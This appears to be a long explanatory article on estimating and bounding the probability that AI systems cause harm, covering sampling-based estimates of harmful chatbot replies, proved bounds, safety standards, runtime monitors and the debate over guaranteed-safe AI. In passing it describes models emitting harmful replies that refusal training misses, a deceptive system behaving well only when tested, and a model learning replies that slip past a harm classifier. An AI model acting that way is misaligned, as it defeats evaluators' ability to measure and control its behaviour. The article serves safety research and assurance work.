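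All of this work concerns single tokens and prompts whose tokens are independent of one another. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long texts or sequences of actions.

### Calculating a probability without samples

For some networks, researchers can estimate an average output without running the network on any input. For example, if z follows the standard normal distribution, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging ten thousand random draws would typically give an error of about 0.006, while the formula takes almost no computation.

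*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to networks with several layers. Like Wu and Hilton's work, it comes from the Alignment Research Center. Its method, cumulant propagation, tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. The algorithm starts with Gaussian inputs, calculates how each layer changes the cumulants up to a chosen order K, and reads off the mean at the output.

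The main theorem concerns networks with a fixed number of layers, n units in each layer and random weights. When the required accuracy is high enough, the best version of the algorithm reaches it with less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to n. The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial. The main experiments used ReLU units, 256 to a layer, and compared errors at equal computing cost:

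| Hidden layers | Cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Larger once K reaches 4 |

Cumulant propagation's advantage grows for rare events. In one test, the network's last hidden layer indicated whether a value exceeded 3, so the average output depended on small probabilities. Estimating a probability below one in 5,695 from 5,695 samples is less accurate than guessing zero. With about as much computation, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for probabilities near 1.8 × 10^−6, a hundred times lower than that threshold. It continued to beat the alternatives down to nearly 2 × 10^−8.

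These results do not apply to a deployed language model. The theorems cover random, untrained networks with Gaussian inputs, and they bound only the average error over the random weights, so a particular network may have a larger error. Training gives the weights structure that the method does not account for. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has no guarantees for partly trained networks.

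An estimate that ignores structure can be far too low. Treating the hash function's output as random gives any particular value a probability of 2^−256, but if somebody picked that value by hashing a secret password, the true probability is the chance that a user types the password. Wu and colleagues expect that methods for trained or deliberately manipulated networks will need information about how the weights were produced, such as a record of the training. Their algorithms also need a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the prompts that people send.

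### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues study how a model's replies vary randomly when the prompt is fixed. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and added no tricks for getting around safeguards. They gave the requests to five models trained to refuse them. Each model answered each request once by choosing the most probable token at every step, then 10,000 times by random sampling at temperature 1. A judge model labelled the replies.

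| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after a single reply but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000. Some replies labelled harmful may be false alarms, since even a rare labelling error has many chances to occur in 10,000 replies. But if false alarms are about as common for every model, they can explain at most 17.9%, the figure for Olmo-3-7B, so most of the result for the two Llama models is probably real.

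Generating 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the replies. The altered distribution Q comes from an unsafe version of the same model, which they make by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, a technique called steering. The vector is the difference between the average activations on safe and unsafe examples. They also blend the unsafe version's token probabilities with the original's, and may let the original model finish the reply after the first few tokens. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests picks the settings that should make the estimates vary least.

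Estimates from 1,000 replies per prompt by the unsafe version generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked on prompts that were not harmful, where the rare events were false statements or flattery of the user. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts cannot use it.

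The comparison leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, so most of the evidence that the estimates are accurate is for probabilities of around 10^−4 or higher. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10^−12 for one request to Phi-4, which 10,000 ordinary replies could not confirm. Such an estimate can be far too low if the original model produces a kind of harmful reply that the steered version almost never produces, as in the example with two prompts.

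### Whether altered models fail in the same way

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measure how closely an altered model reproduces the original's rare outputs. They generated 50 million replies to each of 20 everyday prompts, a billion in total, from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. They labelled each reply for seven behaviours that a program can detect by matching text, such as profanity or a switch into Chinese. They selected 21 pairs of prompt and behaviour as tasks, with probabilities from 10^−5 to 10^−1. The collection is large enough to include hundreds of genuine examples of even the rarest behaviour.

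Each method had to build a sampler that shows the behaviour at least 10% of the time and uses at most twice as much compute per reply as the original model. Xun and colleagues then checked whether the sampler assigns enough probability to genuine examples and whether it overproduces examples that the original would rarely write. The first check uses the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the average of log(p/q) over genuine examples, where p is an example's true probability given that the behaviour occurs and q is its probability among the sampler's examples.

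Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis proved in 2018 that, under mild conditions, importance sampling needs roughly e^D samples, which here means samples that show the behaviour. That is about 150 samples if D is 5, and almost 500 million if D is 20.

None of the methods was both efficient and faithful to the true distribution. Writing a special system prompt or steering the activations took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model and remained far from that distribution. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples kept improving and caught up with these methods after about a million runs. More elaborate training methods from earlier research were generally no better than fine-tuning.

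A faithful sampler that needs a million runs saves little computation. A million ordinary samples would already produce about ten examples of a one-in-100,000 behaviour, enough for a rough estimate of its probability. An evaluator may still want such a sampler in order to see what the failures look like.

These results are compatible with those of Angell and colleagues, whose estimates matched ordinary sampling where they could compare the two, because a sampler can estimate a total probability well without reproducing every detail of the distribution. But in the benchmark, steering often matched the distribution poorly even for short replies from a small model, which is a reason to distrust estimates far below anything that ordinary sampling has confirmed. Xun and colleagues chose this simple setting deliberately, and expect methods that do badly in it to struggle in harder ones.

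### A lower bound from harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of harm instead of estimating it. They treat the possible replies to one fixed prompt as a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Once part of a reply is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful. When the search reaches such a point, it adds that point's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch. No reply is counted twice, so the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm.

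The search may use any method to decide where to look. Nazeri and colleagues prefer branches that are probable and whose activations point in a "harmful" direction, which they calculate much like a steering vector. If the direction is wrong, the search finds less harm, and the lower bound is weaker but still valid. An unfaithful sampler, by contrast, can ruin an importance-sampling estimate without any sign that it has done so.

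In a test of one prompt on Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, each method could generate about 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling produced no harmful reply, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.052 for the probability of one. The tree search proved that this probability was above 4 × 10^−7. If people sent the prompt 100 million times, the proof implies at least 40 harmful replies on average, while the sampling result allows up to 5.2 million.

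The search also produces concrete examples with known probabilities. In another test, it found an improbable token that was still always among the ten most likely, and after which the model gave harmful replies. Ordinary sampling would probably never have found it at that budget.

When harmful replies are common, the proved lower bound is much less informative than sampling. In two tests of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, between 2.5% and 10% of the sampled replies were harmful, but the proved lower bounds were only about 10^−8 and 10^−16. The harm was probably spread over a huge number of replies, each with a tiny probability, and the search could add up only a few of them. A very low proved bound is therefore no evidence that the true probability is low.

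The proof also depends on the definition of harm and on the exact system. Most of the tests counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of a few listed words, so a refusal that mentioned one would also count. The search considers only the 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step, and the published algorithm does not specify whether it rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The bound is valid for a system that uses only those tokens, but it applies to the full model only if the probabilities are not rescaled. Rounding also matters, because a 1% error in each of 128 token probabilities could change their product by a factor of about 3.6.

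### The matching upper bound

The same tree also gives a proved upper bound, which Nazeri and colleagues do not calculate. Every complete reply is either harmful or harmless, so the probability of harm is 1 minus the probability of all harmless replies. If the search has completed some replies and found them harmless, their total probability H is at most the probability of all harmless replies. Let B be the total probability of the harmful branches found. Then

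B ≤ p(x) ≤ 1 − H.

Suppose the first token of a reply is a, b or c, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The search finds that any reply starting with c is harmful, so B = 0.01. It also finds that the reply a on its own is harmless. The model stops after a with probability 0.95, so H = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The probability of harm is therefore between 0.01 and 0.145. The gap of 0.135 is the probability of the replies the search has not explored, which is 0.09 for replies that start with b plus 0.045 for longer replies that start with a.

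The upper bound is usually very weak at small budgets. One bad passage is enough to classify a whole branch as harmful, but a reply counts as harmless only once it is complete, because harm could still appear in the last sentence. A budget of 1,000 tokens covers seven replies of 128 tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.8, one such reply has a probability of about 4 × 10^−13, so seven reduce the upper bound from 1 to about 1 − 3 × 10^−12.

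The bound is tighter when the model nearly always gives the same short refusal. A refusal of 14 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, has a total probability of about 0.75, so finding this reply lowers the upper bound to 0.25. But to prove that harm is rarer than one in a million, the search must find harmless replies with a total probability of at least 0.999999. Even a model that always refuses may phrase its refusals in too many ways for the search to list enough of them.

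An evaluator who gives up a complete proof can get a tighter upper bound by sampling only from the unexplored part of the tree. In the small example, if 1,000 samples from that part were all harmless, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of it is harmful. The upper bound would then fall from 0.145 to 0.01 + 0.135 × 0.003, or about 0.0104.

### From one prompt to many

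An evaluator who knows the exact value of p(x) for one prompt may still know little about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to evade the safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of harm rose from 1.3 × 10^−7 to 0.28 in the most harmful rewording, about two million times higher. For Phi-4, another rewording of the same request raised it from 9.3 × 10^−7 to 0.19. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select overestimates, but a probability near 0.2 is easy to confirm by ordinary sampling. When Angell and colleagues sampled replies to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful replies did appear after fewer attempts.

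In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast such differences. As Angell and colleagues describe it, the method measures how likely each prompt in a sample is to produce the harmful behaviour, then uses extreme value statistics to predict the highest such probability among the many more prompts that users will send.

If F(t) is the fraction of prompts for which the probability of harm is at most t, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds t is

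1 − F(t)^n.

If one prompt in 10,000 has a probability of producing a harmful output above t, the chance of encountering at least one such prompt is about 63% in 10,000 prompts and 99.995% in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably include none, so the tester has to extrapolate from the largest probabilities observed.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 prompts have a probability of harm above 10^−6, ten are above 10^−5 and one is above 10^−4. If this pattern continues, one prompt in a million has a probability above 0.1. But the pattern must break down somewhere, because it also implies that one prompt in 100 million has a probability above 10. It could also underestimate the risk. If a separate group of prompts always produced harm and made up one prompt in 100,000, the test would probably include none of them, and the other results would not reveal that they exist. Extreme value statistics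 failed for the same reason when researchers used them to estimate Lipschitz constants.

Jones and colleagues judged that sampling would take too much compute to measure each prompt's probability of producing a harmful reply. They instead used the probability that the model writes one specific harmful text, which they composed by hand. This is quick to calculate, but it omits every other harmful reply and so can be far below the true probability. Angell and colleagues suggest replacing it with their own importance-sampling estimates.

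One test of this kind of forecast used 30% of a set of 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst cases in the remaining 70%. The predictions were close to the actual worst cases. But the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first, and the random split could place rewordings of the same request in both groups. The result is therefore weak evidence that a forecast from a few thousand prompts would hold for the billions that a deployed model receives.

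## What each kind of result adds to a safety argument

An assurance case connects test results and proofs to the claim that a system is acceptable. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) start from the top claim that the network is sufficiently safe and divide it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. They record assumptions beside the claims that depend on them. An assessor can then ask which claim each result supports and what else has to be true.

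| Result | Claim it supports | What the evaluator still has to assume or show |
|---|---|---|
| Existence theorem | M is a definite number | Everything about the size of M |
| Witness above τ | The system fails on X | The input can occur in use, and h measures real harm |
| Certified upper bound U ≤ τ | No input in X scores above τ | Inputs in use stay inside X, h measures real harm, and the proof is correct and applies to the deployed program |
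| Tail estimate | Scores above τ are rare | Inputs in use follow the tested distribution, and the judge recognises failures |

Only a certified bound or a tail estimate can support a decision to accept the system. The two rely on different assumptions, so an evaluator can benefit from having both.

### A verified region and 30,000 inputs

Suppose a controller reads five numbers from sensors. A verifier has proved that the controller's harm score never exceeds τ in a region R, a box that covers nearly all the readings its engineers expect. The engineers then record 30,000 independent readings from ordinary use, and all of them lie in R. Because 0.9999^30,000 is just below 0.05, they can say with 95% confidence that at most one reading in 10,000 falls outside R. The controller can fail only outside R, so they can say with the same confidence that its failure rate is at most 10^−4.

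If a tester without a proof ran the controller on 30,000 such readings and found no failures, the rule of three would give the same figure. If conditions never change, the proof does not improve the bound.

The proof becomes valuable when conditions change. Suppose a cold winter makes some readings inside R 100 times more common than they were during the test. The failures that the tester's result allows could all be on those readings, so the failure rate could rise from 10^−4 to 10^−2. With the proof, the failure rate inside R remains zero, even if an attacker chooses the readings.

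The engineers can also add a check that compares each of the five numbers with its limits and rejects any reading outside R. The proof then covers every reading the controller accepts, and 10^−4 becomes a limit on how often it refuses to act. If the winter pushes 5% of readings outside R, the controller is unavailable 5% of the time but still never exceeds τ. This works only if refusing to act is safe, which it may not be for an aircraft in flight.

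The sample of readings also takes less work to use than a set of tests. Developers can check whether a reading lies in R without knowing the correct response to it. The sample describes only the inputs, so after retraining the network they can verify R again and keep the same sample. If they had used failures from ordinary tests to guide the retraining, they would need fresh tests.

The engineers must choose R before they collect the sample. If they drew R around the 30,000 readings, every reading would lie inside it by construction.

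Zhao and colleagues illustrate a similar argument with inputs on a line. A verifier proves that the network's answer stays the same within some distance of each known input. If future inputs are spread evenly along the line, the failure rate is at most the share of the line outside these intervals.

For images, such neighbourhoods cover almost nothing. Suppose a verifier has certified a million 784-pixel images, with intensities between 0 and 1, against changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel. The certified boxes fill at most about 10^−542 of the space of possible images. Real images are not spread evenly through that space, but a new photograph is still covered only if it matches a certified image to within 0.1 at every pixel. The argument is therefore much better suited to systems with a few input numbers, such as the collision-avoidance networks, than to image classifiers or chatbots.

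### How far testing can go

Many safety requirements are far stricter than 10^−4. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite requirements of fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft and 10^−12 per hour for a processor in urban trains. The aircraft figure is less extreme than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

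Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such a requirement. If the probability of failure in a 10-hour flight is 10^−9, the average time to failure is about 10^10 hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

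Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the required testing time enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the fall in one program's failure rate after each fix, and estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

As an exception, they note that the expected test time falls to about 16 months if a system receives only one input a day and a tester can run each input in 0.1 seconds. Many neural networks run at least that fast, but the tester also has to check whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it.

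Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a program will run for another s hours without failing, after t hours without a failure, is

t / (t + s).

After t hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is one half, so an observer must see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. A development method's good track record adds little. If the method has succeeded in all ten previous uses, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that it will succeed again.

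An observer who wants to claim more must start with strong, well-founded confidence in the system. A proof can provide such confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini raise two difficulties. The proof may contain an error, in which case the true failure rate could be anything from very low to very high. Even a correct proof is about a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate. They expected better tools to reduce the first problem but not the second.

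### Combining a doubtful proof with tests

Zhao and colleagues propose combining proofs and tests through conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full prior distribution for the failure rate, and a convenient choice, such as treating all rates as equally likely, can make the result more optimistic than the evidence supports. In the conservative version, assessors state only the beliefs about the failure rate that they can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

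Suppose the assessors have initial confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and need it to be at most some larger number p. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε. It puts the rest just above p, where an unacceptable system is most likely to pass the tests. After n tests without a failure, confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

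With ε = 10^−5, p = 10^−4 and 30,000 clean tests, the results are as follows.

| Initial confidence θ | Confidence after the tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 99.3% |

The first row is consistent with the rule of three, which gave 95% confidence from the tests alone. That 95% means that a system with a failure rate above 10^−4 would pass 30,000 tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that a particular system is acceptable also depends on how likely it was to be acceptable before the tests.

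A region proof can supply the starting confidence. In the example with inputs on a line, ε is the share of inputs outside the verified intervals. The doubt 1 − θ covers errors in the verifier and the possibility that nearby inputs have different correct labels. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose θ and expert judgement seems unavoidable. Their method also assumes that the network stays fixed and that inputs are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. An attacker can violate the assumption about inputs, so the method loses the proof's main advantage outside the verified region.

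### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

Another way to reach a strict target is to give a system two components, or channels, either of which can prevent an accident. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000, both fail together on one in a million only if their failures are independent.

Multiplying two channels' overall failure rates to estimate how often both fail can be badly wrong, because the same demands may be difficult for both. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10% of hard demands and never on easy ones. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall, and multiplying those rates gives 10^−6. But even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^−4 of all demands, which is 100 times that estimate.

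Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid. Channel A is complex and fails with probability p_A on a random demand. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a critical way. Let p_B be the probability that B is not perfect. Then, for known values of p_A and p_B, the probability that the whole system fails on a random demand is at most

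p_A × p_B.

The system fails only if channels A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on the demand, so a hard demand that makes A fail does not make B any more likely to be imperfect. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that the system fails on a given demand is at most 10^−5.

The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

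Assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and their uncertainty about the two may be linked. For example, both teams may have worked from the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby show how to allow for this under further assumptions. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, relaxes the condition on the simple channel from perfect to "quasi-perfect".

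An attacker who can always find an input that defeats A raises p_A to 1, so the bound in the formula becomes p_B. An evaluator worried about attackers should therefore spend more effort on proving the simple channel correct than on measuring the complex channel's failure rate.

A neural network will usually have to be the complex channel. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues suggested that developers should aim to train a "possible perfect" network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), who include two of the same researchers, are more pessimistic. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, they consider a perfect network unlikely for any real application because failures are too easy to find, and they recommend running the network alongside a monitor.

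### Bounds obtained by design

Sometimes a designer can limit the harm without analysing the network. If a chatbot can issue refunds, a few lines of ordinary code can reject any refund above $100, whatever the language model writes. To limit the total loss, the code must also cap the sum of all refunds, because an attacker could otherwise ask for $100 a thousand times.

This approach works only for harms that the code can measure and control. In the power-flow networks that Venzke and colleagues studied, a program could reset each generator's output to the nearest allowed value. But total generation might then no longer match demand, and a combination of allowed settings could still overload a line.

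A monitor can also enforce limits that depend on the situation. Suppose a network controls the speed of a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Full braking reduces the speed by at least 5 metres per second every second, so from speed v the car needs at most v²/10 metres to stop. A state counts as safe if the obstacle is at least v²/10 metres away.

Ten times a second, a small program checks whether the car would still be in a safe state 0.1 seconds later if the network applied the engine's maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. If so, the network keeps control. Otherwise the program brakes fully. At 20 metres per second, the car could travel 2.0 metres in 0.1 seconds and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The program therefore takes over when the obstacle is less than about 43.2 metres away.

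If the car starts in a safe state, it stays in one. The check ensures this while the network is in control, and it holds under full braking because the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the distance to the obstacle. The car therefore never hits the obstacle. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it remains valid when developers retrain or replace the network.

In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe emergency braking in terms of a safety envelope, a set of states that the braking system must never leave. Zhao and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for classifiers, called a simplex architecture, in which a simpler, formally verified classifier takes over when the main one has low confidence.

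The braking proof depends on assumptions about the brakes, the distance measurement and the obstacle. If ice reduces the braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and the program intervenes too late. If a second network estimates the distance from camera images and misses the obstacle, the program does not intervene. Rueß and Burton give failed detection as a possible cause of accidents in their own braking example.

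Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor for networks that have no formal specification. It groups the network's past decisions by similarity and surrounds each group with a box. It accepts a new decision that falls in a box of good decisions and rejects one that falls in a box of bad decisions. The monitor's guarantee is statistical and depends on the distribution of inputs, so it is weaker against an attacker than the braking proof. Bensalem and colleagues leave deriving the guarantee for the complete monitored system to future work.

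A bound by design is better than analysing the network when a simple program can measure the danger and has a safe action available. This approach works even if the network is too large for any verifier. Johnson and Butler, researchers at NASA, made a related recommendation for life-critical computers before modern neural networks existed. They argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it.

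The designer still has to consider the fallback's drawbacks. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor that rejects every input makes a network safe but useless. Unnecessary interventions can also be dangerous, for example if a car brakes suddenly in fast traffic. Littlewood and Rushby therefore analyse false activations separately from failures to act.

### What safety standards ask for

Established standards call for a mixture of evidence. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. The strictest, SIL 4, requires fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for a system that acts only on demand. Running 30,000 tests without a failure supports that figure with 95% confidence.

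According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4. Another part of the standard recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Civil aviation has treated software differently from hardware. The 10^−9 requirement that Littlewood and Strigini cite excludes software faults. The aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, on the grounds that the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. Aviation standards do require tests that exercise the individual conditions in critical code.

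That last requirement is hard to transfer to neural networks because a neuron, unlike a line of code, usually has no clear purpose. Researchers have invented measures of how many neurons a set of tests activates, but Bensalem and colleagues report that these measures correlate only weakly with defects. High coverage is therefore much weaker evidence for a network than for conventional code.

Aerospace bodies have begun to publish documents specific to AI. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists a safety assurance roadmap from the Federal Aviation Administration and a joint European and American taxonomy. It also says regulators need new ways to certify systems in which learned perception guides control, such as an autopilot that steers by camera.

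The research that Bensalem and colleagues summarise also combines proof with testing. Its recommendations include formal verification before use, statistical validation where verification does not scale, and monitoring during operation. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), developers relied mainly on independent testing and red-teaming for the most capable AI models. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke failures.

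### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that advanced AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. It would have three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model

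In the braking example, the world model contains the braking power and the stationary obstacle, the specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and a short argument replaces the verifier. The proposal also allows statistics, since the guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm.

Their main argument against relying on tests is that test results are informative about actual use only if the tests resemble it. Attackers look for unusual inputs, conditions change over time, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only then. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release.

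They also compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge builders also rely on safety margins, designing for a heavier load than they expect to compensate for errors in their model. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that software usually has no such measure of load, so an engineer cannot simply add a margin.

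Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a different safeguard: making the world model conservative. If the model includes every effect that an action could really have, plus some that it could not, an upper bound on harm in the model is also an upper bound on harm in reality. Relaxations in network verification are valid for the same reason, and both methods can give bounds too loose to certify even a safe system. For example, no chatbot could pass if the model assumed that any sentence might lead someone to commit a murder.

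Critics doubt that anyone can build a useful world model for the most serious risks. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, software could rarely get accurate enough data about initial conditions to prove a strong guarantee.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology, where researchers do not know what much of our genetic material does. He supports using AI to write verified software, but does not consider this a substitute for work on the safety of general AI systems. He also thinks replacing those systems with verified tools would be uncompetitive.

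Supporters reply that AI is making it much easier to prove theorems and write verified code. This is a good answer to the complaint that formal verification takes too much labour, but it does not answer Dickson's main objection, because a faster prover still needs a correct description of the world.

More recent proposals would have the system learn that description. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured the error of this simplification and guaranteed safe improvements to an agent's behaviour. The proposal is a research programme and does not show that the approach works in an open environment.

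*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction alone does not show that a world model is safe to use. Errors can enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates, and then lead to unsafe decisions.

A world model can be accurate on average and still lead an agent to choose a disastrous plan. Suppose the model correctly predicts the results of 9,999 out of 10,000 possible plans but predicts that one disastrous plan will be harmless and more profitable than any other. Its accuracy is 99.99%, yet an agent that always chooses the plan with the best predicted result will choose the disastrous one every time. To rule this out, an evaluator needs a bound on the model's largest error over all plans, which is another worst-case problem.

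The case for guaranteed safety is therefore strong for systems such as the car, where a few measurable quantities determine the danger and engineers can assume pessimistic values for each. For a general chatbot or agent, nobody has yet built a world model that is both conservative enough to trust and precise enough to let a useful system pass.

### Who defines harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to choose the harm score h and the threshold τ, because a verifier can check whether a system meets a target but not whether the target is right. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the criteria for acceptable risk should ideally come from collective deliberation, because they concern society as a whole. Zhao and colleagues suggest that regulators could set a required failure rate, or that it could be based on human performance, for example by requiring a system to be 100 times safer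 than an average driver.

The same action may also be harmful in one place and not in another. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. It also notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they usually have no mathematical formula. Whether a paragraph is misleading is one such property.

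Developers can train a classifier to imitate human judgements and use its score c in place of h. This can be reasonable for a tail estimate, because an evaluator can have people check a random sample of the system's replies, measure how often the classifier is wrong, and correct the estimate. For example, if a model writes a harmful reply once in 10,000 uses and a filter based on the classifier misses 1% of these, users receive an average of one harmful reply per million uses.

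A single harmful reply that the classifier misses can make a worst-case claim false. A proof that c never exceeds τ shows that h never exceeds τ only if h is at most c for every reply the system can produce. Nobody can prove that relationship when h is a human judgement without a formula. People can check it on samples, but then the claim about real harm is statistical, even though the claim about c is proved. Training a model to lower c can also make the classifier's measured error rate out of date, because the model may learn to write harmful replies that the classifier misses.

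A developer can guarantee a low classifier score without verifying the language model. If a filter blocks every reply whose score c is above a threshold τ, every reply that reaches a user has a score of at most τ. This bound holds for any model and any prompt, even if the classifier gives every harmful reply a score of zero.
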